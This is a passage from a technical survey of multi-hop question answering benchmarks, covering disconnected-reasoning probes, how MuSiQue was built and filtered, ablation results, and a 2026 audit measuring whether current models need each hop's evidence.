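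One test turns each two-fact question into three versions. Two versions each lack one supporting fact, and the model must label these "insufficient". The third has both supporting facts but lacks one distractor, so that all three have the same number of passages. The model gets credit for its answer only if it labels all three versions correctly, so always choosing "sufficient" or always choosing "insufficient" scores zero. A question with n supporting facts needs 2^n − 1 versions, or fifteen for a four-hop question.

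The change reduced HotpotQA's DiRe score for answers from 59.8 to 40.7. The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 F1 to 44.1 on the transformed questions. Part of such a drop could come from having to get three things right instead of one. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question and removed a different distractor from each. Scores barely fell when they required correct answers on all three. They also checked whether the "insufficient" versions still had enough evidence, and found a distractor that could replace a missing fact in only 2 of 115 questions.

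But 40.7 is still a high score for a model that never connects the facts. Such a model can look separately for a passage that dates the Cold War and one about a country's independence, then answer "sufficient" if it finds both, without comparing the years.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found an even simpler way to pass this kind of test. It compared complete sets of MuSiQue passages with sets with one hop removed. A classifier using only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, ranked the complete set higher about 92% of the time. Trivedi and colleagues kept the number of passages equal, which should make length less useful as a clue, but removing a relevant passage still reduces the overlap with the question.

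Changing a name in one passage, which breaks the chain without removing the passage, reduced the classifier's success to 57%, close to chance. But the change introduced a different clue. On HotpotQA, a language model could tell the altered sets from the originals almost perfectly by scoring how natural each passage looked, without following the chain. A high score on a sufficiency test therefore doesn't prove that a model connected the facts.

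Other researchers tried to discourage disconnected reasoning through training, with modest results. In *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to be less confident when a text contained the answer but not the evidence for it. They identified the evidence by measuring how the model's confidence changed when they added or removed sentences. On 1,653 HotpotQA questions that a single-paragraph model had failed, their model scored 44.6 F1, against 30.1 for the baseline with pairs of paragraphs. Most of this gain came from other parts of the method, since the model still scored 40.8 without the evidence training. Guo and colleagues trained a model to make separate predictions from one paragraph and from all the others, so that these predictions would learn the shortcuts. They then left these predictions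 out when answering. For BERT, this reduced the DiRe score for supporting sentences from 64.1 to 54.6, but the score for answers fell only from 47.5 to 45.5. For another model, DFGN, the answer score rose from 44.5 to 48.3.

### What a model could do and what it did

All of these tests check whether a model can answer correctly from partial evidence. If it can, a shortcut or a remembered fact must be available, and the DiRe score estimates how much of the model's total score could depend on these. But the model may reach its answer differently when it has the full evidence. With both facts, XLNet might find 1947 first and use it to select India. With only the India fact, it might choose India because it is the only candidate. The answer is the same both times, so the probe doesn't show whether the model used the date when it had both facts.

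Researchers have tested this distinction directly in natural language inference, a simpler task in which a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis can often guess correctly, because crowd workers tend to write contradictions in recognizable ways. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 600 examples that a model given only part of the input had answered correctly and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise set in a green field, but follows from one set in the Sahara.

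A model trained on the original data, which contained the shortcuts, gave the new correct label 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% of the time for the eighth. It had learned to use the context even though it often didn't need to. Multi-hop models may behave differently, since following a chain is harder than comparing two sentences. But the result shows that a high score on partial evidence doesn't rule out proper use of the full evidence.

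Failure on partial evidence is just as hard to interpret. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes an artificial dataset made by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The two words together give away the answer, but neither does alone. A model given only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model given both can score perfectly using only the code words.

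They found a milder case in real data. Giving a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The model had learned, for example, that if the premise mentions a camera, the boy in the hypothesis probably isn't crying, presumably because people smile for photographs.

Some of the 17.5 points that the probe attributes to combining facts could come from shortcuts of this kind. HotpotQA's supporting paragraphs usually link to each other, so a model could find two paragraphs that share a name and take a date from one of them, without checking the relation the question asks about. Because this shortcut requires both paragraphs, the model would fail when the probe separated them, and its original answer would count as combining facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test captures only one kind of bad reasoning and doesn't check whether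 a model combines facts in a meaningful way.

The probe also errs in the other direction because, as Trivedi and colleagues note, it unfairly penalizes a model that already knows a missing fact and connects it correctly to the rest. This matters more for recent models, which know far more than XLNet did. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that three large language models correctly answered at least 35% of HotpotQA questions whose context an automatic rater had judged insufficient. The paper attributes most of these answers to prior knowledge, because the models also answered many questions correctly with no context.

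This problem affects the sufficiency test less because the model has to determine whether the passages contain the evidence. A model that has memorized when the Cold War began can still detect that no passage gives the date.

On HotpotQA, the probe could test for connected reasoning only by removing whole supporting facts. It couldn't remove an earlier answer from the wording of a later hop, because the dataset doesn't split its questions into hops. Trivedi and colleagues cite this limit as a reason they later built MuSiQue.

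## MuSiQue: a dataset built so that each hop needs the one before

HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote each multi-hop question whole, but Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue's by chaining single-hop questions together. They discarded pairs in which a trained model could answer the second question without the answer to the first. A model that reads only one passage scores about half as much on MuSiQue as on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultihopQA. But models that can connect passages also score much lower on MuSiQue, so only part of the drop comes from removing shortcuts.

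### The MuSiQue condition

Let qᵢ be a hop, aᵢ its answer, C the supplied passages and M a strong trained model. A question meets the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

- for every arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ, M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ
- for every hop qᵢ, M(qᵢ; no passages) ≠ aᵢ

In words, M must fail at a hop when a blank replaces the earlier answer, which guards against skipping the earlier hop. M must also fail when it has the hop's full wording but no passages, which guards against answering from memory. Every k-hop question in MuSiQue needs the first test for each of its k − 1 arrows and the second for each of its k hops, so a complete check takes 2k − 1 tests, which is three for the Namibia question and seven for the Napoleon question.

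Passing all these tests still doesn't guarantee that a model needs every hop. Trivedi and colleagues give the example "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The hops go from Giles to Belfast, from Belfast to Northern Ireland, and from there to the pound sterling. The test for the last hop is "What is the unit of currency in ___?", which a model may well fail. But anyone who knows that people in Belfast pay in pounds can answer straight after the first hop, without working out which part of the UK the city is in. The condition misses this shortcut because it tests the last hop only with the blank left empty, never with an answer from further back in the chain, such as Belfast.

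### One question through the pipeline

The four hops of the Napoleon question began as separate questions, each with its own passage, in SQuAD or one of four other collections based on English Wikipedia. Trivedi and colleagues first cleaned these collections, because small error rates add up when questions are combined. If 5% of single-hop questions were faulty, about 19% of four-hop questions would contain a fault. They ran five trained models on every question and dropped it if no model got even one word of the answer right. They also dropped questions whose answer didn't occur in the passage or whose passage was shorter than 20 words or longer than 300.

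The second step was to find pairs of questions linked by a bridge entity, a named entity that answers the first question and appears in the second. For example, "In what city did Maria Theresa die?" pairs with "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" because the answer to the first is Vienna. The answer to the second question must not appear in the first, and the two questions must come from different passages. The same name can also refer to different things, such as Washington the president and Washington the city. The researchers therefore required an entity tagger to give both mentions the same type, a Wikipedia search to return the same top result for both, and a model that links names to Wikipedia articles to choose the same article for both. People who later reviewed the pairs rejected only 8% of them.

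The third step was the dependency filter. For the Napoleon question, it amounts to six tests:

| Hop | Memory test (full wording, no passages) | Skipping test (earlier answer masked, ten passages) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? | none, since no hop comes before it |
| 2 | Who's mother of Marie Antoinette? | Who's mother of ___? |
| 3 | In what city did Maria Theresa die? | In what city did ___ die? |
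| 4 | not required | When did Napoleon occupy ___? |

The filter used pairs of Longformer models that differed only in their random starting point. The researchers split the questions into five parts so that no model was tested on questions it had trained on. A hop passed the memory test if the two models' average answer F1 was below 50.

For the skipping test, the two models read the hop's supporting passage and nine distractors retrieved by searching with the masked wording. They predicted an answer and the passage that supported it. A hop passed if the average answer F1 was at most 25, or if it was at most 75 and at least one model did not identify the supporting passage perfectly.

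The second threshold is generous. Suppose one model gives the right year for "When did Napoleon occupy ___?" and the other gives a wrong one. Their average answer score is 50, so the hop passes if either model made a mistake about the supporting passage. Trivedi and colleagues chose the thresholds by reading samples of predictions and describe them as a compromise between blocking shortcuts and keeping enough questions.

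They applied the memory test only to the first question in each pair, partly because the skipping test already removes some of the later questions that a model can answer from memory. In a chain, every hop except the last is the first question of some pair, so only the last hop can go untested. This doesn't let a model skip the earlier hops, because a model that remembers when Napoleon occupied Vienna still has to work out that the question is about Vienna.

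The filter kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the later ones, because the models did too well on the rest of the later questions even with the key name missing. Chaining ordinary questions together therefore creates a real dependency in only a minority of cases, at least when the context has ten passages.

The fourth step was to join the surviving pairs into longer questions, which gave MuSiQue six graph shapes. Two-hop questions are all chains. Three-hop questions are either chains, like the Billy Giles question, or have two separate hops that both feed the third. For example, one question asks when the first McDonald's opened in England, but describes McDonald's as what "McDonaldization" is named after and England as the country where Horndean lies. Four-hop questions have three possible shapes: a chain, two hops that feed a third that leads to the fourth, or a two-hop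 chain and a separate hop that both feed the fourth.

To keep the questions varied, the researchers used each bridge entity in at most 25 questions and each single-hop question in at most 100. They also dropped any question that formed part of a longer one. For example, keeping the Napoleon question rules out a two-hop version that starts from Maria Theresa.

The dependencies in the longer questions were tested only in the pairs those questions were built from. Nobody ran the filter again on the assembled questions with their final passages, and a dependency that holds with one set of ten passages may not hold with a different set of twenty.

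The fifth step divided the questions into training, validation and test sets. Two questions overlap if they share a single-hop question, the answer to any hop, or a supporting passage. Trivedi and colleagues removed questions until the training set did not overlap with the other two. If "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" appears in training, no validation or test question can use it, and none can have Vienna as the answer to any hop.

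The sixth step gave each question its 20 passages. The search for distractors used the text of all the hops with the intermediate answers removed. For the Napoleon question, it would tend to return passages about other people's mothers, other deaths and other occupied cities. The search covered only the passages that came with the cleaned single-hop questions, not all of Wikipedia. A distractor for one question may therefore be a supporting passage for another, so its style doesn't mark it as a distractor.

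In the seventh step, crowd workers wrote the final questions. The researchers chose 17 workers from 100 who took a qualifying round. These workers saw the hops and their passages, confirmed that each bridge entity was the same thing in both hops it linked, and wrote one natural question that used every hop. They were paid between 25 and 60 cents per question, depending on its length, and the whole job cost about $11,000. They produced 24,814 questions, 16,899 with two hops, 5,910 with three and 2,005 with four. In the eighth step, the researchers paired each question with an unanswerable version.

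### Scores in 2022

In the version published in 2022, Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with the two older datasets by training models on about 20,000 questions from each, the size of MuSiQue's training set. The best multi-hop model on HotpotQA was Select+Answer, which first picks out the three, five or seven most relevant passages and then answers from those. The best on the other two datasets was a step-by-step system. All scores in the table are answer F1 on the validation sets, though the human scores for MuSiQue also draw on its test set.

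| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Select+Answer | 74.9 | 79.5 | 47.3 |
| One passage only | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Passages without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question without passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

The DiRe score, which estimates how much a strong model can get from separated pieces of the evidence, fell to 37.8 on MuSiQue. The single-passage score fell proportionally further. It was 87% of the best multi-hop score on HotpotQA, 75% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64% on MuSiQue. By this measure, connecting passages matters most on MuSiQue, but a model that never connects them still gets almost two-thirds of the best score there.

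The low scores don't mean the questions were unreasonable, because people scored 78.0 on a sample of 125, using the most common of three workers' answers to each question. The gap between people and the best model was 28 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model could score 50 F1 without reading the question. It also identified the supporting passages with an F1 of 92.0, so those passages must have differed from the distractors in some recognizable way. On MuSiQue, the same kind of model scored 0.0 at finding supporting passages.

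The single-passage model's score of 32.0 on MuSiQue is more convincing than the drop Min and colleagues first saw when they gave their single-paragraph model harder distractors. Much of that drop disappeared after retraining, whereas the single-passage model had already trained on MuSiQue and so had a chance to learn whatever shortcuts remained.

But the comparison still favors MuSiQue. MuSiQue used Longformer to filter its questions, and the single-passage and Select+Answer models also use Longformer to produce their answers. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA weren't filtered this way. A shortcut that Longformer can't find would have passed MuSiQue's filter and then not shown up in the scores.

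Trivedi and colleagues also checked whether the filter had merely selected questions that are hard for transformers, the family of models that includes Longformer. They tested an older kind of network, based on HotpotQA's original baseline, and it scored only 13.6 on MuSiQue, against 51.0 on HotpotQA, so the questions aren't hard only for transformers. This result doesn't show how a stronger transformer would do. Replacing Longformer with T5-large in the Select+Answer model raised its MuSiQue score by 6.1 points, but the researchers found that T5-large needed too much computation to use in their other experiments, including those measuring the DiRe score.

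HotpotQA's DiRe score varies with the model used to measure it. In their 2020 paper, Trivedi and colleagues measured a score of 59.8 with a small version of XLNet. The Select+Answer model scored 68.8 on the same questions.

### Unanswerable twins

The eighth step doubles the dataset. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues picked one hop at random and made a second context in which no passage contains that hop's answer, so the chain can no longer be completed. A model must predict whether the question is answerable from each context, and its answer counts only if both predictions are correct.

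The idea comes from the sufficiency test in the 2020 paper, with two changes. First, MuSiQue has only two versions of each question, regardless of the number of hops. This requires fewer versions but makes the test easier to pass by luck, since random labels would be right for a quarter of the pairs. Second, MuSiQue removes every passage that contains the hop's answer, while the 2020 test removes the annotated supporting facts. The annotators may have missed another passage that provides the same information, and MuSiQue's method is more reliable at removing it.

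On the test set, restricted models lost almost everything and multi-hop models lost about a third:

| Model | Answerable questions only | With unanswerable twins |
|---|---|---|
| Select+Answer | 52.3 | 34.8 |
| Step by step (better version) | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| End-to-end | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| One passage only | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Passages without the question | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Question without passages | 4.6 | 0.0 |

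The zero in the last row is inevitable because a model that sees only the question gets the same input for both twins, so it labels them the same way and is always wrong about one. The fall from 35.7 to 2.3 is more informative because it shows that the single-passage model, which had often found the right answer, could hardly ever tell when the rest of the chain was missing.

The result shows that one passage isn't enough to pass the test, but the models scoring above 30 may not have followed the chain. A model that reads several passages can still look for each piece separately, as it could on HotpotQA. The published comparison for MuSiQue with twins includes the three restricted models but no DiRe score.

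The rule for removing passages may also make the missing evidence easier to notice. If the chosen hop is "In what city did Maria Theresa die?", every passage that mentions Vienna must be removed, including the one about Napoleon's occupation. The twin then lacks two supporting passages, including the one with the final answer. A model could notice that nothing in the context answers the last hop without following the earlier ones. The researchers also checked the labels by hand on a sample of 50 contexts, and one researcher agreed with the recorded label in 45. Because the test requires two correct labels, even a small share of wrong ones limits how well a careful model can do.

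### Which steps made the difference

To find out which parts of the procedure mattered, Trivedi and colleagues built versions of the dataset that each changed one thing:

| Version | One passage only | Passages without the question | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue as released | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| No dependency filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random split into training and validation | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |
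| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 12.4 | 50.3 |
| Ten passages instead of twenty | 28.0 | 5.5 | 54.1 |

Removing the dependency filter raised the single-passage score by 27 points, to about the same as on 2WikiMultihopQA. It also cut the end-to-end model's advantage over the single-passage model, gained by reading all the passages together, from 10.3 points to 1.4. This is the best evidence that masking earlier answers works as its designers intended.

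The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the two versions also differ in who wrote the questions. Crowd workers never saw the pairs that the filter rejected, so a language model trained on MuSiQue wrote the questions for the unfiltered version. The comparison would exaggerate the filter's effect if the model's wording stayed closer to the original hops than a person's would, because that would make the questions easier to match with passages. It would understate the effect if the model garbled some of the questions.

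The random split had an even larger effect, raising the single-passage score by 53 points. A model not given the question could then score 69.5, probably because MuSiQue reuses its parts heavily. In the finished dataset, 7,676 supporting passages fill almost 60,000 places, so each passage is used in nearly eight questions on average. With a random split, the passage about Napoleon and Vienna may appear many times in training, always with the answer 1805, so a model can repeat the date whenever it is given that passage.

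These numbers don't establish that the split matters twice as much as the filter, because the two address different problems. Building questions from shared parts created most of the leakage, so the careful split largely repairs a problem that the method introduced. The filter deals with a weakness that HotpotQA also had.

The split also protects only against models that learn from MuSiQue's training set. It makes no difference for a general-purpose model that has never trained on the dataset, or for one whose training data includes the test questions. For current models, any protection MuSiQue offers must come mainly from the filter and the distractors.

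The source of the distractors mattered more than their number. Switching to distractors from all of Wikipedia raised the single-passage score by almost 10 points. It also raised the F1 for identifying supporting passages from 0.0 to 66.4 for the model that wasn't given the question. Supporting passages evidently differ from ordinary Wikipedia text in ways a model can detect without the question.

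Trivedi and colleagues conclude that twenty passages make the dataset both harder and less open to shortcuts than ten, but their results support the first claim better than the second. The single-passage model scored 28.0 with ten passages and 32.0 with twenty, while the end-to-end model scored 54.1 with ten and 42.3 with twenty. The advantage of reading the passages together was therefore about 26 points with ten passages but only 10 with twenty. The longer context did make supporting passages harder to pick out without the question, but on these figures, the ten-passage version better separates models that connect passages from models that don't. The extra passages seem to have made the task harder mainly for models that use several passages at once.

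### Hops that models can still skip

When Trivedi and colleagues reran the filter on the finished validation set with retrained models, about a fifth of the later hops failed the test for skipping. The filter had still greatly improved the questions. The share of later hops that passed rose from 26.5% among the original candidates to 79.0%, and the share of first questions that passed the memory test rose from 74.5% to 87.7%.

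Some of these failures are a predictable result of filtering questions with only two models. Suppose each model has an even chance of answering a masked hop correctly. If the two filtering models' results are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that both are wrong and the hop passes. When several new models are then tested on that hop, at least one will probably answer it correctly. Filtering with more models would catch more of these hops but leave a smaller dataset.

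About a fifth of the dependencies between hops fail, but the share of questions with at least one failure is higher, because longer questions have more dependencies. If failures were independent and equally common at every dependency, all the dependencies would hold in 79% of two-hop questions, 62% of three-hop questions and 49% of four-hop questions. With the validation set's mix of lengths, about three questions in ten would have at least one hop that a model could answer without the hop before it. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers counted distinct hops, and some hops appear in many questions.

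Longer chains therefore give a model more places to start partway through. This may partly explain why the end-to-end model scored about 42 F1 at every length, while the step-by-step system did much worse on longer questions. If every hop had depended on the one before, errors should have built up for both.

But skipping straight to the last hop probably doesn't explain the whole score. If a fifth of last hops can be answered this way, they would add only about 20 points. Hops that passed under the generous threshold and partial credit for near misses could add some more. Four-hop questions might also have easier last hops. Or the end-to-end model may have combined facts on some questions without making a separate error at each step, as the other system did. Separate DiRe scores for two, three and four hops would help decide between these explanations.

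The DiRe scores also look less impressive next to what the same kind of model could do with all the evidence:

| | DiRe score | Select+Answer with full evidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.8 | 74.9 | 0.92 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 63.4 | 79.5 | 0.80 |
| MuSiQue | 37.8 | 47.3 | 0.80 |

MuSiQue has a much lower DiRe score than 2WikiMultihopQA, but the ratio of DiRe score to ordinary score is the same for both. This suggests that much of the gap in DiRe scores comes from MuSiQue being harder in general, which lowers scores with and without connected reasoning. If the dependency filter had mainly removed shortcuts, MuSiQue's ratio should have been lower too.

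The two scores come from separately trained models, one trained on ordinary questions and the other on questions with parts of the evidence missing. The models may succeed on different questions, so it doesn't follow that 80% of the ordinary model's correct answers on MuSiQue came from disconnected reasoning. If 10 of the 37.8 points came from questions that the ordinary model got wrong, the overlap would be 27.8 points, or 59% of the ordinary model's score. A better estimate would require comparing the models question by question, as Trivedi and colleagues did for XLNet in 2020.

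The number of hops also affects the ratio, because the probe can divide the evidence for longer questions in more ways and keeps the best result. Almost half of MuSiQue's validation questions have three or four hops, while all of HotpotQA's have two. Some divisions also leave most of the chain intact. A model that skips the first hop of the Napoleon question but correctly performs the other three can get full marks on the probe, even though it has reasoned through several steps.

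The ratio may also be too low, because the probe can't detect a shortcut that needs passages from both groups, and a stronger model might find shortcuts that Longformer missed. The ratio is therefore best read as a warning against treating the fall from 63.4 to 37.8 as the amount of shortcut use that MuSiQue removed.

A smaller problem is that some questions are faulty. Tao and colleagues reviewed a sample of 80 MuSiQue questions by hand and excluded seven because the question or its recorded answer was ambiguous, incomplete or invalid. Checking whether a model can skip a hop doesn't establish that the assembled question makes sense. On a faulty question, a model that follows every hop may get no credit, while one that guesses what the dataset's makers meant is marked correct.

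The dependencies also seem weaker for newer models than for Longformer. When Tao and colleagues removed the evidence for one hop at a time, three models from 2026 still answered 65.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 87.4% when they had all the evidence.

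## Removing the evidence for one hop: an audit of current models

One way to test whether a model needs a hop is to delete the evidence for it and ask the question again. Tao and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, published such an audit of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max in September 2026. On the three standard datasets, correct answers stayed correct after 73% to 83% of the deletions on average. This is strong evidence that the models often don't need the supplied text for every hop, but weaker evidence that they skip hops, because many of the answers that stayed correct probably relied on remembered facts.

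### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

A model first answers each question with all its passages. It then answers again once for every hop, each time without that hop's evidence. The Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR) covers only the questions that the model answered correctly the first time. It is the average share of their hops whose removal makes the model fail:

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) Σ_{i ∈ I⁺} (1/|Hᵢ|) Σ_{h ∈ Hᵢ} (1 − Dᵢₕ)

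Here I⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with all the evidence, and Hᵢ is the set of hops in question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without the evidence for hop h, and 0 otherwise.

The question about the currency used where Billy Giles died has three hops, which lead to Belfast, Northern Ireland and the pound sterling. Suppose a model answers it correctly with all the evidence. Without the passage about Giles's death, it wrongly answers "the euro". Without the passage that places Belfast in Northern Ireland, it still succeeds, because it learned in training that people in Belfast pay in pounds. It also succeeds without the passage on Northern Ireland's currency. The three values of 1 − D are 1, 0 and 0, so the question contributes 1/3.

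Now suppose the model correctly answers one other question, which has two hops, and fails it when the evidence for either hop is deleted. That question contributes 1, so BNR is (1/3 + 1)/2, or 67%. Each question has equal weight, regardless of how many hops it has. Weighting each hop equally would give 3/5, or 60%.

A model might also fail because deleting any text disrupts it. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted a similar amount of text from outside the supporting passages. On MuSiQue, the two deletions differed in length by at most five tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) or 5%, whichever was larger.

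The control matches the amount of text but not its position, which can also affect accuracy. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, divided an 18-passage context into thirds and moved the two supporting passages. Small models' accuracy on MuSiQue changed by about 8 points on average when the passages moved to a different third, but by only about 2 when they moved within a third. Deleting one passage barely shifts the others, so position probably had little effect on the audit's results.

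The prompt told models to answer from the passages and output only the answer, and it did not give them the option to decline. Another model then graded the answers without seeing the passages, so a correct answer counted even if it came from memory or a guess.

### Results on the standard datasets

The audit used 790 MuSiQue questions (430 with two hops, 244 with three and 116 with four) and 300 from each of the other datasets. All figures are percentages:

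| Dataset | Model | All evidence | Irrelevant text removed | One support removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 28.9 |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.7 | 87.8 | 68.2 | 25.2 |
| | Qwen 3.7 Max | 86.1 | 87.3 | 64.0 | 28.2 |
| | **Mean** | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.7 | 81.3 | 68.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.7 | 81.5 | 69.0 | 16.9 |
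| | Qwen 3.7 Max | 82.3 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 15.6 |
| | **Mean** | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3 | 88.1 | 71.3 | 19.3 |
| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7 | 90.0 | 75.6 | 17.0 |
| | Qwen 3.7 Max | 88.7 | 89.3 | 76.6 | 14.8 |
| | **Mean** | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |

In the control, deleting irrelevant text hardly changed accuracy, so the drop after deleting a supporting passage came from losing that evidence. On MuSiQue, though, about 3% of correct answers became wrong after deleting irrelevant text, compared with about 25% after deleting a supporting passage. A small part of the measured BNR may therefore be noise.

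Tao and colleagues ran most conditions only once, which they list as a limitation. They ran one test on the FRAMES dataset three times, and Gemini's BNR was 5.2%, 7.6% and 7.1%. Differences of two or three points between models in the table may therefore mean little.

### Skipping hops and knowing facts both lower BNR

BNR doesn't show whether a model used a hop internally, as Tao and colleagues point out. Suppose three models answer two-hop questions. The first performs both hops and knows nothing beyond the passages, so its BNR is 100%. The second also performs both hops but can recall any missing fact, so its BNR is 0%. The third always skips the first hop, finds the answer in the last passage and knows nothing else. It fails only when that passage is missing, so its BNR is 50%. The third model therefore scores higher than the second, even though it never reasons in steps.

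The third model, which skips every hop except the last, still needs the passage containing the final answer. If it has no other way to get that answer, its BNR must be at least 50% on two-hop questions, 33% on three-hop questions and 25% on four-hop questions. For the audit's mix of MuSiQue questions, the minimum is about 41%.

The measured 27.4% is well below this. Even if every failure happened when the last hop's passage was missing, the models must have answered correctly in about a third of those cases. Skipping the earlier hops can't explain these answers, because the passage needed for that shortcut was gone. The models must have remembered the answer, found it elsewhere in the context or guessed it. By the same reasoning, the minimum for HotpotQA's bridge questions is 50%, but BNR on the whole dataset was 16.6%.

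This calculation doesn't rule out that a model skips an earlier hop when the evidence for that hop is missing. Separate results for each hop would help distinguish shortcuts from memory. If a model still gives the answer without the first passage, it could be using either one, but if it still gives the answer without the last passage, a shortcut is a much less plausible explanation.

### How much models can answer without passages

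Several research groups have tested models on these datasets with no passages at all. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, used this test to check how much their search system owed to the model's own knowledge. *ReaRAG* (2025), which describes another search system, includes a similar test, and the earlier results from Fang and colleagues cover nine models. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for a selection:

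| Model, without passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 10.0 | not tested | 2.0 | *ReaRAG* |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 28 | 12 | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4 | 23.1 | 13.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 33 | 17 | Fang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 25.0 | Kim and colleagues |

Every model tested on more than one benchmark scored lowest on MuSiQue. The scores probably understate the models' knowledge, because exact match is strict. By a more lenient measure, QwQ-32B scored 35.0% on HotpotQA and 11.0% on MuSiQue. Models may also decline to answer when they have no passages. In *Sufficient Context*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it.

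Even GPT-5's 25% is far below the 65.4% that the audited models scored on MuSiQue with one support missing, but recalling one missing fact is much easier than recalling a whole chain. If a model remembers the fact for each hop with probability q, independently of the others, it answers a two-hop question with probability q² when it has no passages and q when only one is missing.

We can roughly estimate q from GPT-5's scores. If the questions have the same mix of lengths as in the audit, its 25.0% exact match implies a q of about 0.57. Its answer F1 of 37.6, treated as a probability, implies about 0.68. In the audit, an average of 72.6% of correct MuSiQue answers stayed correct after the evidence for one hop was removed, so memory for single facts could account for most of those answers without the models skipping any hops.

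But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a model knows each fact independently of the others. If a model tends to know either all of a question's facts or none, q would be close to its score without passages, and memory would explain only a third to a half of the surviving answers. GPT-5 is also not one of the three audited models. Testing those three without passages, and then on each hop separately, would give a much better estimate.

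There is more direct evidence that strong models fill in missing hops. When Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to refine sub-questions for their search system, the model often completed the hop from memory, supplying bridge entities that the system hadn't retrieved.

Removing questions that a model can answer without passages doesn't solve this problem. Han and colleagues applied such a filter to one set of 338 MuSiQue examples, and it removed only 14. They note that it reduces answers from memory but doesn't eliminate them. For example, a model that has never heard of Billy Giles won't know what currency people use where he died, but it may still know Northern Ireland's currency.

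*CUE-R* (2026), a study of how individual retrieved passages affect answers, found that removing both supporting passages did far more harm than removing either one alone. This pattern would appear if the model could fill in one missing fact but not two, or if it could find a shortcut through either passage.

### Evidence in other passages

A model can also still answer correctly because another passage contains the deleted fact. MuSiQue's unanswerable twins reduce this risk by removing every passage that contains a chosen hop's answer. *SELD* (Lei and Liu, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these twins. When a model had answered correctly with the original passages and gave a complete answer with the twin, it repeated the correct answer 18.3% to 22.4% of the time.

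That is far below the survival rate in the audit, but redundant passages may not explain the difference. Lei and Liu's models are much smaller and presumably store fewer facts. Lei and Liu also required an exact match, and removing every passage with the hop's answer often removes more than one supporting passage. Running the three audited models on the twins would give a fairer comparison.

The supporting passage may itself lack the fact it is supposed to provide, so deleting it may remove nothing the model needed. *ConRAG* checked 2,066 MuSiQue questions and found that 312 (15%) had at least one annotated link that no document supported. Other automatic checks suggest a bigger problem. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), a search system found the annotated passage but not the needed fact for 27.3% of hops. The rater in *Sufficient Context* judged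 55.4% of sampled MuSiQue contexts insufficient. The 55.4% figure is probably too high, since people scored 78 F1 on MuSiQue, but even 15% would noticeably lower BNR.

### Memorized test questions and guesses

A model could also have seen the test question and its answer in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one new question, then let it keep writing. If the model reproduced another complete test question and its answer, neither of which was in the prompt, they counted that item as leaked.

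ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of it. The DeepSeek model reproduced only 3.3% of DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, and 0.3% of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These low rates make it less likely that DeepSeek V4 Flash memorized whole benchmarks, but the 20 benchmarks tested didn't include HotpotQA, MuSiQue or 2WikiMultihopQA. The test also misses items that a model learned only in paraphrase or in later training.

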